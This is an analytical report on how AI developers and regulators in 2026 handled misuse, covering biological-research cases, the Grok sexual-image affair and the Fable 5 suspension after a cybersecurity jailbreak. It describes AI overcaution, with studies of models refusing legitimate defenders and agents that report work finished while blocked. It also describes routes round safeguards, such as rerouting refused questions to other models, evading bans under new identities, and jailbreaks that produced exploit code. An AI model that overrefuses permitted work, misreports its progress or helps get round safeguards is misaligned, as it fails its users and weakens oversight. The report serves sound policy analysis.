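A trial of this size could miss a fairly large effect. If half the participants had AI and 10% of the others succeeded, AI would have had to raise the success rate to about 28% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is still reassuring about those models, because it shows that good answers from a model don't automatically lead to good laboratory work, but it is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

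Those models are far better at biology. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic also had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to particular targets, a first step in developing many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for laboratory testing. Nearly half of them worked, compared with the 10% to 15% typical in the field.

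That experiment didn't test whether a novice could do the laboratory work, because professionals did it. Developers wrote their first thresholds with novices in mind, but the clearest evidence of useful help now concerns people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 specialists in national security. 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main threat was that AI lowers the barrier for less skilled groups and states. These results are informed opinion, not a measurement of how much difference AI makes.

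### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. It believed it was the first AI company to publish such evidence. Anthropic banned the accounts, and in that sense the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) is accurate, but the company's classifiers stopped all the relevant requests in only one case.

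| Research | Effect of the classifiers | What the researchers got |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for changing a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous | Blocked every related request | Help from other companies' models; later, editing help from Claude |
| Experiments on how a virus adapts to mammals | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models | Weeks of mostly clerical help |
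| Grant application on how viruses evade the immune system | Didn't block it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus | A full draft from Opus 5 in about an hour |
| Collection of venom molecules, with a tool for designing new ones | Let most of it through | Help with the collection and the tool |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Let most of it through | Help with the design work and progress reports |

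The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant any harm. All this research could also lead to medicines, vaccines or better warning of natural outbreaks. An Anthropic employee said the company didn't know whether the virus research at a military institute was meant for weapons, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The cases therefore show that the block can stop or weaken help with dangerous research, but not that it has ever kept anyone from building a weapon.

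The first case is a much clearer example of displacement than the South Korean bank intrusions. The scientists reached Claude through a platform that hid their location. The platform's developer, who knew they disliked being refused, built a system that sent sensitive questions to a competitor's model instead, using Claude to write much of the code. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

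The second case is more encouraging. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher could use only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for it. Anthropic estimates that these gave far less help than its best models would have, so the block was useful even if it didn't end the project.

In the last two cases, the classifiers worked as designed. Anthropic built them to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules, and their stated aims were mostly medical. A classifier that stopped them would also have stopped a great deal of ordinary drug research.

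David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted every case. He concludes in the group's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the risks remain manageable. That fairly describes the five cases, except that the first operator came back. But a company can only publish the cases it finds. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, and it can't know how many others it missed.

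### DNA orders as a second barrier

Anyone who wants to build a pathogen from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. A check on those orders doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used, so it can catch someone who relied on an open-weight model or never used AI at all.

The US government published guidance on such checks in 2010. Companies check who is ordering and whether the sequence matches a known danger. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the work on that guidance, describes this approach in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) and says it is still in use.

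The screening guidance has three well-known gaps. It is voluntary, so a company can save money by ignoring it. The experts who wrote it were much better at listing dangerous sequences than at judging why somebody wanted one, which You now regrets. And a list works best against known dangers. Bettelheim and Owens cite a warning from researchers at several universities that AI models can design sequences that escape screening software. The lists and software will need constant updating, much like the classifiers on an AI service.

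Two imperfect barriers are better than one, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose nine attackers in ten are novices with a 2% chance of getting past each barrier, and the tenth is an expert with an 80% chance. Each barrier alone would let through about 10% of all attackers. If the barriers failed independently, about 1% would get past both. But the same experts tend to defeat both barriers, so about 6% would get through, nearly all of them experts.

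DNA screening could also alert the police in time to act, if the supplier reports an order for a dangerous sequence. Such an order is harder to explain away than a question to a chatbot, and the buyer still has laboratory work to do after placing it.

### What the block costs biologists

Critics of strict blocks can argue that the blocks mostly burden honest biologists, who vastly outnumber attackers and ask their questions openly. A determined attacker can disguise a project as medical research or use another company's model. Some of the people in Anthropic's cases did so, though not necessarily to cause harm.

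An average error rate can hide how often a classifier wrongly blocks biologists. If one harmless request in 200 concerned research biology, a classifier that wrongly blocked a tenth of those requests and no other harmless ones would have an overall error rate of just 0.05%. A virologist might still be blocked every day, even though most users would never notice the classifier.

Anthropic went much further with Fable 5. It launched the model in June with almost all biology blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. In August Anthropic announced that a new classifier had cut biology requests sent to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors gained most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

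Denying researchers the best help could lead to deaths. Suppose a block reduces the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by 1 in 100,000. On average, it saves 100 lives a year. If the same block caused a two-month delay to a medicine that would save 1,000 lives a year, about 167 people would die whom the medicine could have saved. If the reduction were 1 in 10,000, the block would save 1,000 lives a year and easily justify the delay. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to say which case is closer to the truth, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the block.

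Defenders of the block can reply that it takes away less than the critics suggest, because a biologist whose question goes to Opus 5 still gets help from a very capable model. Most people who can disguise a weapons project as medicine know what real medical research looks like, and a novice may not. Experts who can get through remain a serious problem, but removing the block for that reason would help novices too.

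The more practical answer is to identify the biologists. In September Anthropic enrolled the first members of its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it runs with the US government. Members can use Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions on biology. At first only some US organisations had access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company had expanded the programme by November and was accepting applications from organisations doing biomedical research.

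After its five cases, Anthropic concluded that programmes of this kind are the only safe way to offer the most advanced help with biology. But a project at a respectable institution can still be harmful. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have passed an identity check and answered every question about their intentions honestly. A company that admits scientists on the basis of such checks therefore has to keep monitoring what they do with the model.

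## Sexual images of real people: why limits on access were not enough

Unlike a biological weapon, which takes materials, laboratory skill and usually many answers from a model, a sexual image of a real person takes one photograph and one short request. In January 2026 the social network X tried to contain this misuse by limiting who could use its image tool, and did not block the images themselves until six days later.

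### The Grok affair

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which owns X, makes the chatbot Grok. Late in 2025, a new feature let people on X alter photographs of others with requests such as "put her in a bikini" (AFP, *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026). Grok's account then posted the result publicly. Plain requests worked without a jailbreak.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

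X began by threatening the users. A spokesperson told reporters that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, TechSpot reported. Grok's own account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", which Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted on 3 January. (A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its makers were doing.)

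On 8 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. By then California's attorney general was investigating xAI, and several countries had blocked Grok or begun their own inquiries.

### Counting the images

Three groups counted separately, over slightly different periods.

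Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample and extrapolated to an estimated 4.6 million images. It counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The research group AI Forensics published its count in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) and used Google's Gemini model to judge ages.

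| Count | Images examined | Period | Share judged sexual | Share appearing to show children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% (women only) | Not reported |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | 0.5%, all sexualised |
| Bouchaud | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% in minimal attire | 2%, aged 18 or under |

The newspaper's share comes to about 1.8 million images in nine days, and CCDH's to about three million in eleven. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* converts the larger figure to 190 a minute. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over how it had collected data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. This dispute matters less here because the shares in the other two counts are also very large.

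CCDH's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from an artificial picture adds more uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. That is too definite, because the number is an estimate and a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition.

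The counts don't measure consent or how many people the images depicted. CCDH's definition of a sexual image would include Musk's picture of himself, and one woman could appear in thousands of images. But even if many of the images showed consenting adults, a great deal of abuse would remain. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

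### What the paywall could do

Limiting access to subscribers was a friction control. It raised the price of an account but didn't make each image harder or more expensive to make, so subscribers could keep making them.

X could reasonably expect fewer images, because most people who join in a craze won't pay to continue. Conger and colleagues report that the number did fall significantly. X could also expect to know more about the remaining users. Figueiredo (2026), in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, points out that only people who had given full account and payment details could now use the feature. That made the threat to punish them more believable, at least where their payment details were genuine.

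The measure also had large gaps. It covered requests to Grok's account, but Gold reported in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation* that everyone could still use an "edit image" button on pictures posted to X. Futurism noted that subscribers could still undress people in images, and that Wired had found Grok's website producing extremely graphic images for free, some of which appeared to show children.

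Lawmakers and victims called restricting Grok's image generation to paying subscribers "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). X could have made the restriction more effective by closing the gaps in its paywall. But even a perfect paywall would have been insulting, because subscribers could still have made fake nude images of strangers, and X would have been taking money for the tool. Knowing a subscriber's name might help the police, but only after the image had been made.

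### One image, one victim

The critics relied on a principle that most discussion of spam can ignore: each image wrongs the person in it, and is often a crime, however many others are made. The total harm also grows with the number of images, as with any volume harm. One woman who found a sexualised picture of herself on 5 January replied, "Immediately delete this." Telling her that X expected to make far fewer such pictures the next week would not have addressed the wrong already done to her.

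Nobody can undo the harm to a woman whose colleagues have seen a sexual image of her, whereas a bank can refund a phishing victim. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, describes such material as sexual violence and abuse against individuals. On that view, an operator can't treat any daily number of these images as acceptable, just as it couldn't for assaults.

A good counterargument is that if each image is a serious wrong, preventing many of them is a serious benefit, and the women spared have as strong a claim to protection as the women who aren't. The newspaper's estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If the craze would otherwise have continued at that pace, and the paywall cut it by 80% during the six days before the block, the paywall prevented 960,000 images. Both assumptions are only for illustration, and the craze might have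 faded anyway.

The benefit would have been uneven, though. Suppose a subscription deters nine in ten of the people who want to make such an image. A woman with one malicious acquaintance would then have a 10% chance of becoming a victim, but a singer or politician whom dozens of people want to humiliate would very probably still be a victim.

As a stopgap, the paywall was better than doing nothing, but a crude block would have been better, and X could have imposed one at once. It could have switched off all edits to photographs of people, on every route to Grok, until it had a working filter. Honest users would have lost an amusing feature for a few days. Anthropic accepted a much bigger loss when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

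X kept the paywall after 14 January as an "extra layer of protection", according to LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026). The paywall is better used this way, alongside a block, because it makes it more expensive to open new accounts and keep looking for a way around the block.

### Whether the block holds

TechSpot's article on the announcement mentioned reports that users could easily get past the restriction. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly didn't respond to requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual content in private. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, had already reported that people used the app to make sexual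 images of children aged 11 to 13.

Blocking one route can still prevent a lot of abuse, even though anyone it stops can turn to a "nudification" site, which exists to undress people in photographs, or to an open-weight image model. Those tools don't publish the images on a large social network, where the victim often sees them. Experts on online harassment told Conger and colleagues that this publicity, along with the scale, set Grok apart. Some users who wanted an audience will therefore not bother with a private tool, which may spare some of the people they would have targeted.

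The evidence on the block is now old. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January and welcomed the block three days later, but kept the case open. According to Digital Policy Alert, it then planned for its researchers to audit X and Grok with test accounts in February and March. Ofcom's October update on the case gave no results for the block. The January checks show that the block had gaps in its first week, but they don't show how well it works in December, after xAI has released several newer models.

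### What the law now requires

In Britain it was already illegal to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an image made with AI. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create or request such an image, so when the victim is an adult, the offence no longer depends on anyone else seeing it.

British law puts weaker duties on the tools. X must take proportionate measures to keep illegal images away from its users and remove them quickly. But Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover pictures that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. A user could therefore commit a crime by asking for an image while the regulator had no power over the service that supplied it. (Pornographic services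 must check ages, which is a separate duty.)

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic images of a real person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, companies that provide AI systems break the law if they intend a system for this use, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

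For general-purpose tools, the law is closer to a requirement for effective blocking than to the "outright ban" described by Michael McNamara, who helped steer it through the European Parliament. It accepts state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, and it requires companies to correct misuse they learn about. The possible safeguards it lists include usage restrictions, refusal training and filters. A paywall could therefore be one of a company's safeguards, but it would hardly be enough on its own.

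The ban leaves out much of what happened in January. A picture of an adult in a bikini generally falls outside it because the intimate parts aren't exposed. X's rule against revealing clothing is stricter than EU law on this point.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and Britain also now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed limit. The American requirement comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish these images. A deadline shortens the time an image stays up, but it can't stop anyone from making the image, and two days gives others plenty of time to save a copy.

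### Investigations without an outcome

Eleven months after the affair, neither of the main European investigations has produced a finding against X. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that had let unverified accounts see some pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists a possible fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Britain's privacy regulator opened its own inquiry into X and xAI in February.

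The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. An official said at the time that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to a press report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports, one of which rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that new bans will help much if regulators don't enforce existing duties.

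The nudification sites will be harder for regulators to reach than X because many are small and based abroad. On 3 December, the day after the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though one day is too soon to judge the ban. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Manipulated images of only eight were online at the time, while 22 appeared on pages that linked their names to a tool for making such images.

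Shultz and colleagues therefore want app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to share responsibility. Cutting off a site's card payments or removing it from an app store is a friction control on the seller. The site may move to another host or take cryptocurrency, but fewer people will find it, and some who do will give up before making an image of anyone.

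## How strict a block should be: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A stricter block also stops more legitimate work, so a developer has to decide how many legitimate requests to stop for each harmful one it catches.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones. That is 95 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones a day, so only about one blocked request in 527 is malicious. The next table compares this setting with a looser and a stricter one. The numbers are all invented, but the stricter a classifier is, the more legitimate requests it usually blocks for each additional malicious one it catches.

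| Setting | Malicious requests that get through | Legitimate requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20 | 5,000 | 63 |
| Middle | 5 | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| Strict | 1 | 500,000 | 112,500 |

If each false positive costs an honest user a dollar's worth of time, moving from the middle setting to the strict one is worthwhile only if a harmful answer does more than $112,500 of damage on average. Hardly any phishing emails do that much, but help with an attack on a power grid might. If blocked requests fall back to a weaker model whose answers are nearly as good, so that a false positive costs the user only five cents, the threshold falls to $5,625.

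Attackers can also try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 14 tries at the middle setting and 69 at the strict one.

A test of only harmful requests can't measure this trade-off, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, giving more weight to the refusals. For now the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Deciding what to refuse is harder in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing.

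### What refusals cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate defenders, using 2,390 requests from a US competition where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore came from a defender with permission to do the work. The three models tested refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

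The refusals fell most heavily on some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Users who said they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6%. To check whether people simply mention permission when they ask for riskier things, the researchers rewrote the requests without the claim. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself caused much of the difference.

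A model has good reason to ignore a user's claim to be a defender, since an attacker can type "I'm on the blue team" just as easily. Treating the claim as a warning sign makes sense only if attackers make it more often than defenders do, and a study without attackers can't show that. Such a study also can't show how much misuse the refusals would have prevented. Verified access avoids relying on the claim by checking identity outside the conversation.

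All three models date from 2024, so the percentages probably don't describe current models. It is also unclear whether the 12.2% includes vague answers. The paper counts evasive and vague answers as refusals, but Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls the same 12.2% outright refusals and says that vague answers would raise the figure.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals favour attackers, who can use models without safeguards while defenders keep to their employer's approved tools. This is only partly true, because an attacker who needs the best closed model meets the same refusals. Their warning about AI agents is more convincing. A student can rephrase a refused question, but an agent responding to an attack at night may be unable to, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it has finished.

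### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic later published the rules behind Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, self-spreading malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
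| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, configuring firewalls, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The large fraction in the third row makes up most of the safety margin, which is the set of requests that Anthropic stops on purpose even though they are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so some benign requests also fall into the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

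A wide margin catches harmful requests that look slightly more innocent than they are. It also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks. An attacker who gets a request just past the classifier usually receives help that falls within the margin, such as a list of simple flaws that other models could have found anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak goes further and gives the attacker one kind of dangerous help.

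The margin also makes jailbreaks harder to interpret. The more harmless requests a developer blocks, the more ways there are to get past the block without obtaining anything dangerous. Each of these looks like a failure of the safeguards, and someone outside the company may not be able to distinguish it from a jailbreak that gives dangerous help.

On launch day Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it expected to block some harmless requests at first, because it wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could. Mowshowitz defends that choice in his review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic would not have released the full model without safeguards, so the practical alternative to getting Opus in 5% of cases was getting it all the time. This is a good argument for most users, but it is weaker for people whose work falls mainly inside the margin, who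 paid Fable's higher price and often got Opus anyway.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's interface for software developers blocked flagged requests by default unless developers switched the fallback on. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The classifiers blocked 43 of them with an error message, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

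The safeguards blocked all 15 questions on school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 on virology. Anthropic has since narrowed the biology classifier. None of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, nor were the 15 on computer security, but 15 questions are too few to rule out a true blocking rate as high as 18%. The security questions tested knowledge, and the cybersecurity classifiers may be more likely to block requests to carry out a task. The tester warns that a single error can stop a whole group of agents working together, in which case a false positive would cost much more than one dollar.

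### Thirty days of records

Anthropic stores Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, which helps it both find attackers and block fewer harmless requests. When the company learns of a new jailbreak, it can search the stored traffic for others who used the same method. It can also check which blocked requests were harmless and retrain the classifiers. According to Anthropic, it doesn't train new Claude models on the data, logs every time an employee views it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. The storage rule also applies to customers who use the model through another company's cloud service.

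Some business customers could previously use Claude without Anthropic keeping their data. A law firm or hospital that had promised its own clients that nobody would keep their data would then have to break that promise or stop using the model. Keeping records also makes it possible to hand them to a government, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" are now closely connected.

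In September Anthropic offered businesses a system that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining the data, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. The system came out with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that this could become the new pattern for a release, with a company answering customers' complaints as well as offering a better model. Monitoring without records can still catch an attack in progress, but it presumably helps less when a company discovers a jailbreak two weeks late and wants to know who has already used it.

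### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

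Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. The company didn't comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

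Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after more than 18 days offline. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

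### The case for suspending it

Amazon's spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on possible security risks and that it doesn't share the details, which neither confirms nor denies that Amazon made the first call. The directive didn't explain the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so the fullest account of the government's reasons comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios.

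One of them accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have stepped in if the company had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. An administration official said the government had singled out Anthropic because other companies' models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Any model that reached that bar, the official said, would have to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its own defences. This is the argument for giving defenders a head start, with the government as one of the defenders.

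The best argument for the suspension is that nobody knew how far the method could go. Amazon's examples showed only what its researchers had obtained, and a more skilled attacker might have used the same method to obtain much more. By Anthropic's account, the model behind the safeguards was better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The UK's AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. A suspension can also be lifted later, while a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid may do permanent harm.

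Suppose officials saw a 5% chance that the method would extend to serious attacks, which would do $10 billion of damage before Anthropic could fix the gap. The expected damage would be $500 million. If a week offline cost Anthropic and its customers $300 million, pausing for a week would be right, even though the method would prove harmless 19 times out of 20.

But the same calculation gives a reason to end the pause early. If a few days of testing cut the chance to 0.5%, the expected damage would fall to $50 million, and a second week would no longer be worth the cost. The real numbers are unknown, but an argument based on uncertainty gets weaker with each day of testing that finds nothing worse.

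### Anthropic's case

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated its launch-day view that it probably can't prevent every jailbreak. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the successful ones quickly. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

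The company also argued that the jailbreak had given away nothing special. It later reported that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models that it named in its test of the exploit could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any ordinary defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. (Anthropic had given her the report, so it chose this particular expert.)

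This is strong evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it doesn't show what else the method could have produced. We depend on the two weeks of testing that followed to judge that. Anthropic says the method exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, and that government testers from CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see what most of the 18 days achieved. But this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, in an announcement about settling its dispute with the government.

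Anthropic was also a little too generous to itself in saying that the method "only involved routine defensive cybersecurity work". Its own rules class writing exploits as high-risk, and Fable 5 is supposed to block high-risk work. The demonstration exploit may have been useless to an attacker, since many other models could write it, but it was more clearly something Fable 5 should have blocked than a list of simple flaws would have been.

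The argument about halting the industry is right about a general rule of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks. Every developer's safeguards have such jailbreaks, so the rule would remove every model. The official's version applied only to models at Mythos's level. In June that meant Anthropic alone, but it covers more companies as others improve. It has no effect on GLM-5.3, because anyone can download that model.

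Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem. They restrict access by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. They barred Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom may have been needed for the repair. They also covered Mythos 5, even though the jailbreak made no difference to its users, whose cybersecurity safeguards had already been lifted. As a result, defenders went more than two weeks without a tool for finding flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

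Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process. When Fable 5 returned, the company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

There is little sign that attackers benefited from Fable 5 after its return. Anthropic's September report on misuse, which covers cases up to August, includes only one case involving a model of this class, and it was distillation. But Anthropic describes the cases as notable examples, and it can report only the misuse it finds. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater hacking ability. The new safeguards still produced fewer false positives than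 Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic therefore began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores on four criteria:

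| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already give the same help | The help significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The method works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough |
| Discoverability | Finding the method takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | The method is public or very easy to find |

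Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the other three scores. Otherwise, the total of the four scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for example if there is no quick fix or if several open jailbreaks are more dangerous in combination.

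Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep records, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. If somebody had jailbroken an AI model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. The other scores would have depended on the jailbreak method. A method that found only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, but an assessor could still raise the level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software.

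Jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the jailbreak adds nothing. The model would do just what it would have done years ago, but the tools available to everyone else have improved.

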